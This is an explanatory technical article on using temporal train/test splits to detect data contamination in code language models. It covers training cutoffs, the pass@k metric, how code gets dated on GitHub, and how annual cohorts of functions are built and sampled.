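# Temporal Train/Test Splits for Code Models: Testing on Code Newer Than the Training Data

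## What a temporal split is and what it is meant to test

A temporal split is a way of testing a code model, a language model used to write, complete, repair or analyse program code. The tester sorts the test code by date into code from before the model's training data ends and code from after, then compares the model's scores on the two. The training data should not include the newer code but may include the older code, so a good score on the older code could come from recall. The method appeals to researchers largely because the companies behind the best-known models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often have only the date to judge whether a model was trained on a piece of code.

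### How a model comes to have seen the test

Most public code sits in repositories, project folders on sites such as GitHub that hold a program's files and the history of their changes. Developers of code models copy these repositories in bulk. In May 2020, OpenAI collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories to train Codex, an early code model, then filtered out files that looked machine-generated or malformed (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). For PolyCoder, a smaller model, Xu, Alon and colleagues cloned popular repositories in 12 programming languages in October 2021, dropped very large and very short files, and removed exact duplicates, which left 24.1 million files (2022, *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*). During training, the model repeatedly receives the code up to some point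 and predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which no data entered its training. A crawl made in October 2021 includes whatever the repositories contained at the time, some of it many years old. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, identify a problem with this. Developers prefer recent snapshots because they want models to learn current libraries, but those snapshots still contain every old bug fix that nobody has since removed. They looked at six common collections of bug-fixing tests and found that over 85% of the tests' source repositories were in The Stack v2, the largest public training set for code. More than half of the fixes that the tests require were still in place in their repositories.

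Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in the training data. If a test asks for a function that converts Roman numerals, and the training set contains forty copies of one solution, training makes that exact sequence of tokens probable. The model can then reproduce the solution without working anything out, which is called memorisation. Generalisation is success on material the model has not seen. A grader that only runs the program records the same pass for both. Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 problems in their HumanEval test by hand to avoid contamination, because GitHub already held solutions to problems from many sources. For example, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site.

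Exposure can also help without verbatim copying. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites an experiment in which models had to name the faulty file in a project from the text of a bug report alone. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, and up to 53% on other repositories. Some of that gap may come from more helpful bug reports, but familiarity with the projects' layout is an obvious possible explanation.

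### Scoring with pass@k

The usual score for generated code is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts by the model is correct, where "correct" means that the program passes a set of tests. Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore generate a larger number of attempts, n, count the c attempts that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

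for each problem, then average over the problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one.

If 3 of 10 attempts at a problem pass, pass@1 is 3/10, or 30%. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The simpler formula 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83%, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.

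The post-cutoff drop is the score on pre-cutoff code minus the score on post-cutoff code, in percentage points. Its size depends on k, the number of attempts per problem. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each older problem on any one attempt and a 45% chance for each newer one, the drop is 15 points at k = 1. At k = 5, the scores are 99% and 95%, so the drop is only 4 points.

### Four ways to keep test code apart from training code

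Splitting by date is one of several ways to separate training code from test code. To see how these ways differ, suppose a company trains a model on public code up to 30 June 2024. Its crawler collects a calendar library from 2019 but misses a chess engine from 2022. Two more repositories appear in 2025. One is a recipe site written from scratch, and the other is a travel planner whose author pasted in the calendar library's date parser.

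| Split | What the tester needs | Test code in the example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Control over training | Some functions from all four projects | Parts of one project fall on both sides |
| By repository | Control over training | Whole projects, say the recipe site and the travel planner | The pasted parser |
| By list of training repositories | Open training data | Chess engine, recipe site, travel planner | The pasted parser, unless the tester also searches the files |
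| By date | A reliable cutoff | Recipe site, travel planner | The pasted parser; the chess engine is lost for no reason |

Researchers long split their data at random. In *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked at 18 papers on models that write comments or name functions. They found that 15 had shuffled samples from all projects together and none had split by date. They then trained several models with each kind of split, and the random split always gave the highest scores.

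The choice of split could even reverse a ranking. On one set of test functions, the model Code2Seq beat Code2Vec by 28.8 to 13.0 when both had trained only on other projects. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. When both had trained on earlier code that included the same projects, Code2Vec won by 53.9 to 40.6. Code2Vec names a function by retrieving a name from its training data, which works well if that data includes the project's own past. A split by date can thus leave a lot of familiar code in the test, because old projects keep adding code that resembles their earlier code. Testers who want to avoid this use only repositories created after the cutoff.

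Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, trained CodeBERT, a small code model, to recognise changes that fix security holes. F1 was 0.88 with a random split, 0.76 with a split by repository and 0.58 with a split by date. The split by date was harder than the split by repository here but easier in Nie and colleagues' data, so neither is the stricter test in general.

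All of these researchers trained their own models. Someone testing a finished commercial model cannot choose its training data, so they cannot use a random split or a split by repository. If the training data are public, they can still exclude those data from the test set. Xu and colleagues did this for two open models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, by removing every repository that appeared in the GitHub portion of the Pile, the models' public training set. They could not do the same for Codex because OpenAI had not released its training data. In such cases, the remaining option is to split by date.

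### The inference and its three assumptions

A temporal split relies on the fact that a model cannot have seen code that first appeared after its training data ended. If the later code is otherwise like the older code, in the same language and on similar subjects, the model's skill should help it equally on both. If it then scores 60% on the older code and 45% on the newer, the 15-point gap measures how much exposure helped. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) calls the training cutoff a natural experiment because the problems were divided by date rather than by an experimenter's choice. The paper describes the two groups as "probably" seen and "probably" not seen.

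The argument assumes that the cutoff is right, that the later code is new, and that the earlier and later sets are equally hard, but any of these assumptions can be false.

The stated cutoff may be wrong or incomplete. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff for GPT-4 but acknowledged that training included a small amount of later data. Some developers now give a separate date for each stage of training. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training data run to September 2025 and the data for its later training to May 2026, so a tester who relied on the earlier date would count eight months of possibly familiar code as unseen. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources that the review examined. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues had to assume a cutoff for Google's Code Bison in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, a later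 version of the 2023 study.

Old code may also carry a new date, like the date parser in the travel planner. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) adds less obvious ways a model may have seen material before its recorded date. People may discuss a bug in a public chat before anyone files a report, or the same change may appear on several hosting sites under different dates. A model's developer may also have had private access to material before its publication. Like errors in the cutoff, these errors put familiar code into the supposedly unseen set, which tends to raise the score on that set and make the drop look smaller than it should.

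Harder new code can cause a drop without any contamination, and easier new code can hide a drop that contamination would have caused. Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024), in *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, compared Python functions from 2018 to 2023. They explicitly assumed that old and new code are equally difficult, and measured the complexity of their samples to check. Loose and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. They slid a fixed-size window along their dated collection and trained a new model at each position, and F1 on the code changes fell from 0.62 to 0.29. Over the same stretch, a growing share of the test code came from projects absent from the training portion, and a shrinking share consisted of security fixes. Loose and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to the changing mix of projects. Each model had trained only on the earlier part of its window, so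 it would have been wrong to read the fall as evidence of contamination.

### A clean score or a detector

Testers use temporal splits for two purposes, which require different assumptions. The first is to get a score that memorisation has not inflated. This takes only the post-cutoff code, and it assumes that the cutoff is right and the code is new. The older and newer code need not be equally difficult, because they are not compared, but the score describes performance on that particular sample and may not carry over to other work. The second purpose is to detect contamination, which requires code from before and after the cutoff and depends on all three assumptions.

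*Perish or Flourish?* (2026), a study of functional programming languages, used a temporal split to look for contamination. GPT-4o's pass@1 on Java was 52.0% for tasks from before its training cutoff and 32.8% for later ones. Its Scala score dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%, while its OCaml and Haskell scores stayed low and stable. The study interprets the drops as a sign of possible contamination and links the stable scores to the scarcity of OCaml and Haskell in training data. That is plausible, and a difference between languages is better evidence than a single drop. But the OCaml and Haskell scores were low to begin with, so they had little room to fall.

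*InteractBench* (2026), a test built from contest problems, looked for a sudden drop in pass@1 by averaging it over all problems released from a given year onwards, then moving that year forward. The scores of six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, changed only gradually. This is evidence against a single sharp boundary as the source of the scores. It is weaker evidence against contamination in general, because averaging over all later years spreads a sudden drop across several points of the curve.

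Both uses became established in 2023. Training on the past and testing on the future was an older idea, but researchers now applied it to finished models that someone else had trained. In March of that year, Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* then narrowed the dates, finding that the model regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 and none from after 12 September, which matched its stated cutoff. Roberts and colleagues extended these spot checks into a statistical study of dated problems. For repository code, *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) used a temporal split to get a clean score. It newly crawled GitHub for repositories created between 9 February 2023, the latest date covered by The Stack (the predecessor of The Stack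 v2), and 3 August 2023. After excluding forks, which are copies of other people's repositories, it had 1,075 Python and 594 Java projects. LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems tagged by release date, followed in 2024.

### The date of the code and the date of the model

Code is "post-cutoff" only relative to a particular model. Jarmak writes the rule as an inequality: a task is eligible for a model only if the task first appeared publicly after the model's training cutoff. For a model with a cutoff of June 2025, a bug report first published in August is eligible and one from May is not, even if a benchmark's makers gathered both in September. For a model with a cutoff of June 2026, neither is eligible. The RepoBench repositories were new to models trained on The Stack but predate the cutoffs of more recent models.

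Testing one model on code from different dates measures the post-cutoff drop. Comparing successive models on the same code instead tracks progress, but each newer model is more likely to have trained on that code, which may account for some of its gains. Jarmak recommends reporting results on currently eligible code and adding results on a fixed set only where a trend line is necessary. A drawback of the rolling results is that two models released six months apart are tested on different tasks.

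The supply of eligible code is also shrinking. *Beyond Passing Tests* (October 2026) lists stated cutoffs ranging from June 2024, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss, to June 2026, for Anthropic's then-current models. The latest cutoffs left only a few months of code to test on.

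## Establishing when each model's training data ends

A single model can have several cutoff dates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the company's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives February 2025, while its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested the model's recall and arrived at October 2024.

These dates measure different things. Anthropic calls February 2025 the reliable knowledge cutoff, the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The training data ends in July 2025. October 2024 is an effective cutoff, the point at which the model's knowledge runs out in a test. A temporal split needs the July date, because the model may have trained on code from March 2025 even if it knows little else about that month.

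Evaluators usually take the developer's stated cutoff and check whether later stages of training used newer data. If the developer states no cutoff, they use the model's release date instead. They then check the date by testing the model's knowledge.

### Stated cutoffs and later training

Developers label their cutoff dates differently. Anthropic lists both a reliable knowledge cutoff and a training data cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, and both are June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a "knowledge cutoff" of 30 April 2026. This may not be when the training data ends, because Anthropic uses "knowledge cutoff" as a column heading for its reliable-knowledge dates, which can be earlier than its training data cutoffs.

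A stated cutoff may also cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Post-training uses material such as conversations and worked coding tasks, which can be much newer. StarCoder, an open code model, was trained on The Stack, a dataset of code from repositories named in records ending in March 2022. StarChat, which is based on StarCoder, was then trained on a set of conversations uploaded in April 2023, as Cao and colleagues found from the upload history. The gap between the two stages' data is 13 months, compared with eight for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

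xAI made Grok 4.6 from Grok 4.5 through additional post-training, so Grok 4.5's pre-training cutoff does not limit what Grok 4.6 was trained on. According to xAI, the additional data included anonymised records of work in Cursor, a code editor. These records could contain code that programmers published only later, so even a correct cutoff would not guarantee that newly published code was absent from the training data.

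### The release date as an upper bound

No data can enter a model after its developer fixes its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so the release date is the latest possible cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, note that this limit is firm for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but less reliable for models that run only on a company's servers. The company can change the model behind a service after release. GitHub Copilot, for example, came out in June 2021, but Cao and colleagues report that GitHub switched it to GPT-4 in November 2023, with training data up to April 2023.

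The release date must also belong to the exact version under test. Pęzik and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1-0528 as released in January 2025, but that is when the original R1 appeared, and the 0528 version followed in May. Cao and colleagues dated open models by finding the first change in each model's upload history that added the weights, since the earliest changes often added only a description or a licence.

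Using the release date is safe but discards any usable code written between the end of training and the release. DeepSeek (2026) describes the sources of V4's training data in its model card but gives no cutoff, so a tester who had only the card would have to use the release date, 24 April 2026. Other documents can sometimes supply an earlier date. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, took a date for DeepSeek V4 from the company's separate public summary of its training content. It found no stated date for Alibaba's Qwen3.6, so it estimated one.

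Some researchers accept weaker evidence. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) put the training cutoff of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 at the end of 2023, based on a GitHub comment by a contributor to the later Qwen3. They relied on community discussions and blogs for Mistral 7B Instruct. Jia found that unofficial cutoff trackers contradicted one another on DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot models.

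The table gives dates for some models in use in late 2026. The last column assumes that the model cannot search the web during the test. Jia warns that several 2026 services turn on search or other tools by default, and no cutoff applies when search is on.

| Model | Known dates | Earliest code to count as unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reliable knowledge to February 2025; training data to July 2025 | August 2025 |
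| DeepSeek V4 | Released 24 April 2026 | 25 April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Knowledge cutoff 30 April 2026 | May 2026, if the date covers all training |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Pre-training data to September 2025; later data to May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Training data to June 2026; released 1 September 2026 | July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | On the EU market from 12 August 2026 | 13 August 2026, if xAI has not changed the model since |

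Anthropic's *Models overview* also gives June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic lists the same month for the newer Fable 5.2. Anthropic refers readers to a separate page for the training-data dates, which a tester should check before using June as the boundary.

### Testing what the model knows

If no date is available, a tester can ask the model about dated events and look for the point where its answers start to fail. Pęzik and colleagues selected 1,713 questions about hard-to-predict news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. An algorithm then searched the scores in date order for abrupt falls in the average.

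Grok 4 averaged 1.67 until November 2024, its stated cutoff, and then dropped. Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor way to date its training data. When the researchers asked Grok 4, its answer was about a year too early. The answer from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was further off, at September 2021 when the stated cutoff was in mid-2024.

The method based on news questions can mislead too. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier fall may mark the end of an initial round of pre-training. But their results show a fall on either 19 or 26 February 2023 for eleven models from nine developers, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a round of training at the same time. A change in the questions, or in web text that all the companies use,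 seems a better explanation.

Refusals can also make a model's cutoff look earlier than it is, because the model may refuse questions it could answer. Developers train some models to decline questions about recent events, and Grok 4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% around its cutoff.

Jia used financial history instead of news. He gave each model a month and asked how the market had moved, usually repeating the question 20 times. He set the effective cutoff at the last month for which the model's tendency to recall an outcome stayed above a fixed threshold. Twelve of the 15 models gave usable results, with cutoffs from December 2023 to October 2025. The other three gave only guesses. Seven of the twelve had official cutoff dates. The effective cutoff was three to eight months before the official date for five of them, the same for one and a month later for one. The estimates are fairly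 rough, since changing the randomness of the answers moved one model's cutoff by four months.

Obscure facts are particularly bad markers of when training data ends. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on the names of challenges from Hackergame, a Chinese hacking contest held every year since 2014, with solutions published on GitHub. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, made up the names, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, listed about 19 real ones from 2023. GPT-4o's failure cannot mean that its training data ended before 2014.

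For a temporal split, a knowledge test can only justify moving the boundary later. If a model reliably knows about events after its stated cutoff, the stated cutoff is too early. If its knowledge seems to stop before that cutoff, some later code may still have been in the training data. Pęzik and colleagues put the effective cutoff of gpt-oss-120b at September 2023, but treating code from early 2024 as unseen by that model would be a mistake.

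### Why knowledge runs out early

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in models with public or well-described training data. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so the version with the lowest perplexity is the one that best matches what the model learned. The method requires the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which many commercial services do not provide.

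For three families of models trained on the Pile, the lowest point was March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. For RedPajama, the lowest point was in mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most of these old versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where even a recent crawl contains many old copies. Deduplication filters missed copies that differed in small ways, such as spacing or citation numbers. RefinedWeb, another training set, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still included copies of its articles from other sites.

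Thin coverage of the last months has a similar effect. People write about an event for years afterward, so a crawl from June contains much less about May than a crawl from two years later would. Code accumulates in the same way, so a library released in May has few users and few copies by June.

Training data may also combine a repository snapshot from one month with web pages from another, so a test based on news gives little evidence of when the repositories were copied. A snapshot can also have more than one date. Cao and colleagues treat The Stack as ending on 31 March 2022, the last day of the records that supplied its repository names, whereas RepoBench treats it as running until 9 February 2023. If a list of repositories is older than the download, the download will include code added in between. This later code matters less to a tester who uses only repositories created after the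 list was made.

Directly dating the code a model was trained on would be better, but Cao and colleagues found that perplexity could hardly distinguish functions from before a cutoff from those after it. They compared different functions, which vary in predictability for many reasons. Cheng and colleagues had an easier task because they compared versions of the same page.

### One window for all models or one for each

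Once every model has a cutoff date, the tester can test them all on post-cutoff code from a common window or give each model its own window. Suppose a tester has code from every month between January 2025 and November 2026 and wants to test three of the models above.

| Window | Pre-cutoff code | Post-cutoff code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | January–July 2025 (7 months) | August 2025–November 2026 (16 months) |
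| GPT-6 Astra | January 2025–April 2026 (16 months) | May–November 2026 (7 months) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | January 2025–June 2026 (18 months) | July–November 2026 (5 months) |
| Common to all three | January–July 2025 (7 months) | July–November 2026 (5 months) |

The common window makes the ranking fair because every model attempts the same tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* used one for contest problems, taking only contests held after every model's cutoff. But the window can't start until after the latest cutoff, so in the example, the 11 months from August 2025 to June 2026 go unused. Adding a model with a later cutoff would shrink the window further.

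Separate windows use all 23 months for every model and give a better estimate of each model's drop, but their scores are harder to compare across models. If tasks from late 2025 happen to be easy, they raise Haiku's post-cutoff score but not the other two models'. A sensible compromise is to rank models on the common window and measure each model's drop on its own window. It also helps to leave out the cutoff month, as Jia did for his reference model, because a date such as "June 2026" doesn't give the day collection stopped.

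A single split date is safe for all models only if it falls after every model's cutoff. Jia showed models economic data with the dates removed and asked them to identify the period. The test used a fixed 17-month window that was supposed to follow the cutoff, but nine of those months fell before one model's effective cutoff. That model got the year right in 11 of 16 usable answers (69%) across the whole window, and in three of eight (38%) for the remaining months.

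### What a wrong date does to the result

The study of annual Python samples by Cao and colleagues gives inconsistent training data end dates for two models. For one of them, GPT-3.5, the table gives September 2021 and the text gives May 2021. Rudyk and colleagues also give September, citing Microsoft's documentation. If September is right, a tester who used May would count four months of seen code as unseen.

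Cao and colleagues' table lists May 2022 as the cutoff for ChatGLM2, a Chinese model, but in the text they assume only that its training data predate October 2023. Suppose the model has seen all code from before October 2023 and scores 60% on seen code and 45% on unseen code. A tester who relies on the May 2022 date will treat code from June 2022 to December 2023 as unseen, although the model has seen the code from 16 of those 19 months. With equal amounts of code from each month, the "unseen" score will be 57.6%, and the drop will appear to be 2.4 points instead of 15. Cao and colleagues partly protected against such errors by adding a sample from after October 2023, later than any cutoff they give.

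An error in the test's date causes the same problem. Rudyk and colleagues based their test on CoderEval, a set of coding tasks. They give its publication date as February 2024 and chose six models with cutoffs before then. Cao and colleagues traced CoderEval's release on GitHub to 28 January 2023, so the tasks were already public before the cutoffs of five of the six models.

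## Collecting code by date and building annual cohorts

Once the tester has a cutoff for the model, they also need a date for the code. Git and GitHub record several dates for the same code, and these can be years apart.

Suppose a programmer writes a function on 3 March 2023 and saves it as a commit, a recorded change to a project. She proposes the change publicly a week later, and the project's maintainer merges it into the main version on 2 June. In February 2025 the maintainer moves the project to a new repository, and in May he renames the file. For a model with a training cutoff of June 2024, the function is pre-cutoff code if we date it by its commit or merge. It is post-cutoff code if we date it by the new repository's creation or the file's first appearance under its current name, even though anyone could have copied the function from March 2023 onwards.

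| Date | What it marks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repository creation | Someone set up the project on GitHub | The project may arrive with years of older code, or gain new code years later |
| Commit | A programmer's computer recorded the change | The programmer can enter any date, and rewriting the history can change it |
| Merge | The change entered the main version | The change may have been public for months already |
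| First appearance of the file | The earliest commit with a file of that name | Renaming makes old code look new, and functions added later look old |
| Last push | Someone last uploaded a change | Correcting one typo makes a ten-year-old project look current |

Most collectors use the creation date, which GitHub sets itself. *SIEVE* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes a tool that builds collections of functions and classes from GitHub. The tool selects repositories by creation date because the last push date shows recent activity, not when someone wrote the code.

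A repository's creation date is a poor guide to the age of code added later. In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) studied how programmers name things in repositories created between January 2015 and September 2025. They grouped the repositories by creation date but analysed the code as it stood when they downloaded it, which for their main sample was between July 2025 and January 2026. They found that the creation date and the date of the latest commit fell in the same quarter for only 68% of the repositories. In some cases the latest commit was older than the repository, which can happen when someone uploads an existing project along with its history. These figures are approximate because programmers can set commit dates to any value.

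The two errors affect different sides of a temporal split. Later additions put unseen code into the older cohorts, so a "2019" repository downloaded in 2026 may contain functions the model wasn't trained on. Imported projects put code the model was trained on into the newer cohorts. If a model does better on code from its training data, both errors make the post-cutoff drop look smaller. The tester can fix the first error by using a version of the repository from before the cutoff. Repositories created after the cutoff don't need this fix, since any later additions also postdate the cutoff.

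### How Cao and colleagues built their cohorts

Cao and colleagues wanted Python functions from every year between 2018 and 2023, but existing datasets did not reach the most recent months. They took the code up to 31 March 2022 from The Stack. For the rest, they searched GitHub for Python repositories created between 1 April 2022 and 31 December 2023, with permissive licences and more than 50 stars. GitHub users star projects to bookmark them, and researchers often treat stars as a sign of quality. The search produced 15,743 repositories.

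They then extracted the functions and dropped any that were inside a class or another function, had an empty body, or were under three lines long. A model could attempt the remaining functions without seeing the rest of the project, although they may still call other functions. The functions they sampled from these averaged 15.88 lines, with little change from year to year.

From each year's functions they drew 384 at random. These samples are the annual cohorts Code-2018 to Code-2023, with 2,304 functions in all.

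Calendar years rarely line up with training cutoffs. GitHub Copilot's cutoff is April 2023, so Code-2023 mixes about four months of code that may be in its training data with eight months that should not be. The extra cohort from after October 2023 avoids this problem. Keeping the exact date of every function is more flexible, because the tester can then regroup the code for each model.

### What a sample of 384 can measure

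The number 384 comes from the standard formula for estimating a percentage. Suppose a model can complete a share p of all the functions collected for one year. Its score on a random sample of n functions will differ a little from p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of p. Calling that distance E and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

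Cao and colleagues chose 95% confidence and a margin of 5 points, so E is 0.05. The score is unknown in advance, so the usual practice is to assume p = 0.5, which makes p(1 − p) as large as it can be:

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 0.9604 / 0.0025 ≈ 384

The required sample size depends very little on how many functions are available. A year with 10,000 functions would need a sample of 370, and a year with a million would need 384.

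The ±5 points apply to one model's score on one cohort. The post-cutoff drop is a difference between two scores, each with its own error, so its margin is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The tester would need 768 functions in each cohort to reduce that margin to 5 points.

The formula also assumes that the functions are independent, but functions from one repository often share an author and a style. Suppose the 384 functions come from 96 repositories, four from each, and results within a repository have a correlation of 0.2. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6. The sample is then as informative as 240 independent functions, and the margin for one cohort widens to 6.3 points. Taking only one function per repository avoids this correlation.

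The margin of error covers only random variation from sampling. If the pool of functions for 2023 differs from the earlier pools in some way other than its date, a larger sample will measure that difference more precisely but won't remove it.

### Weak points in the construction

The pools differ because the 50-star minimum applied only to the newer code. Cao and colleagues say the filter left them with fewer functions for 2023, and argue that this is harmless because they sample only 384. That answers the concern about quantity, but the filter also changes the kind of code in the cohort. A student's abandoned exercise could enter Code-2019 but is very unlikely to enter Code-2023. If popular projects contain tidier and more conventional code, the filter may partly explain why most of the models scored higher on Code-2023 than on Code-2022.

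Code-2022 mixes three months of unfiltered code with nine months of filtered code. The source changes on 31 March 2022, which is also the date Cao and colleagues use as the cutoff for StarCoder's main training data. For StarCoder, they cannot separate the effect of the cutoff from the effect of the minimum star count. They could have applied the same minimum to the older repositories, because The Stack records star counts.

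Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) found that roughly 40% of the permissively licensed files in *The Stack* were duplicates or near-duplicates, and removed them from the version that Cao and colleagues describe. Cao and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates from their own crawl, so the newer cohorts may contain more repeated code.

The paper also gives two totals for the functions collected: 2,493,174 in the abstract and 12,493,174 in the body. The digits match except for the leading 1, which suggests a typing error. The larger figure is almost certainly right. According to the body, 2023 had over a million functions, fewer than in previous years, so the six years must total more than six million. The error doesn't affect the results, which depend only on the samples.

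A more important discrepancy is in the source of the older code, which Cao and colleagues name as The Stack v2. They describe 358 programming languages, 2.9 terabytes after deduplication, and dates from January 2015 to March 2022. These details fit the first version of The Stack. Kocetkov and colleagues report 358 languages and about 3 terabytes for that version, and they drew its repository names from GitHub activity between the same dates. The Stack v2 has more than 600 languages and includes code from 2023.

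If Cao and colleagues used v2, some of their "newer" repositories could also be in the older corpus, contrary to what they intended. If they used the first version, the functions are hard to date. Its documentation lists no creation or commit date for a file, only the dates of events such as the first and last star given to a repository that contains it. Cao and colleagues mention commit time as an example of a date to group by, but do not explain how they assigned a year to each function.

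Without the rule Cao and colleagues used to date the code, nobody else can rebuild the older cohorts. Kocetkov and colleagues downloaded the files between November 2021 and June 2022, so if Cao and colleagues used repository creation dates, a function in Code-2018 could come from a project that began in 2018 but have been written as late as 2022. If they used commit dates, they needed information from outside the dataset.

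### Other ways to collect by date

RepoBench's window of repository creation dates starts on 9 February 2023, which Liu and colleagues took to be The Stack's cutoff. According to the dataset's documentation, that was the deadline for programmers to have their code removed from version 1.2. The documentation gives the year as 2022, but the previous version's deadline was in November 2022, so 2023 must be correct. The code downloads for The Stack had ended in June 2022, so the late start was safe but excluded several months of usable repositories.

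RepoBench also includes older code from a dataset ending on 16 March 2022. Of the older repositories, Liu and colleagues kept only those with 32 to 128 Python or Java files, but they set no such limits for the newer ones. This is reasonable for their purpose, because the older code was optional training data and only the newer code served as the test. However, a tester who compared scores on the two sets to look for contamination would be comparing medium-sized projects with projects of every size.

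Tamura and Tsugawa sampled up to 2,000 repositories for each programming language and creation month, with no star minimum. Sampling by month is useful because GitHub has grown so quickly that a simple random sample would have consisted largely of recent projects. Their candidates included an average of about 75,000 Python repositories per month over the whole period, but about 341,000 for September 2025. They limited repositories to between 10 and 5,000 kilobytes, measured at the time of collection. This limit may affect the cohorts differently, because older projects have had more time to outgrow it.

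In *Code2LoRA*, Hotsko, Li and colleagues (2026) required fewer stars for newer code. They were testing a method for adapting a code model to individual repositories. Their main set has 512 Python repositories with at least 300 stars each, and they cut off the commit histories at 1 April 2025. For a separate test set, they wanted repositories created after that date. Too few of these had 300 stars, so they lowered the minimum to six and found 92 that met their other requirements. They also accepted a second type of licence.

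The newer projects differed from the older ones in ways that affect the scores. The task was to fill in the expected value in a line of test code, and the typical answer was 7 characters long in the newer set and 12 or 13 in the older one. Short answers are easier to match exactly, so Hotsko and colleagues compared methods only within the newer set. Their design works for that comparison, but the difference in scores between the two sets cannot be used to measure contamination.

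A gap between the older and newer periods offers some protection against wrong dates. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) took older code from repositories that existed before January 2022 and newer code from repositories created after July 2024, and checked that the newer repositories had not existed earlier. An error of a few months would not move a project from one group to the other. The paper's goal was to train models on new code without losing old knowledge, so changes in software between the two periods were useful. For a contamination test, two and a half years of change in libraries and coding habits is a drawback, because it can also make the scores differ.

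### Young repositories and equal observation time

Young repositories have fewer stars and commits mainly because they have had less time to collect them. If two projects each gain four stars a month, one created in January 2022 has 96 stars by January 2024, and one created in October 2023 has 12. A 50-star minimum keeps the first and rejects the second, although they are equally popular. The newer project would have to gain about 17 stars a month to pass. The same threshold therefore selects ordinary projects from 2022 but only unusually successful ones from late 2023.

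Commits build up in the same way. Hotsko and colleagues collected the commits that added or changed these lines of test code. The newer repositories averaged 21 of these commits each, compared with 130 in a similar test set of older repositories. Some of this difference probably comes from the newer set's lower star requirement, because popular projects attract more contributors.

Other filters depend on age less obviously. SIEVE has an optional setting that keeps only professionally run projects. It requires a software licence, at least one release and at least two contributors, then drops the quarter of the remaining projects with the fewest pull requests (proposed changes) and issues (bug reports and requests). Projects take time to acquire all of these, so a tester who runs this filter once over projects from 2019 and 2026 together will tend to remove more of the newer ones.

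Repositories also disappear over time. Kocetkov and colleagues started with 220.92 million repository names from seven years of GitHub activity, but only 137.36 million (62%) were still publicly accessible. An old cohort collected today therefore includes only repositories that have stayed public, while a new one also includes projects that their owners will soon delete.

The remedy is to observe every repository at the same age. With an observation time of 90 days, the tester uses the star count, commit count and code that each project had 90 days after its creation. Past star counts can be recovered from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. A project from 2019 with 600 stars today may have had only 15 at that age, and the tester uses the lower count to compare it with 2026 projects. This also makes the projects more alike in maturity. Tamura and Tsugawa suggest that differences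 in maturity may explain part of the difference between their cohorts.

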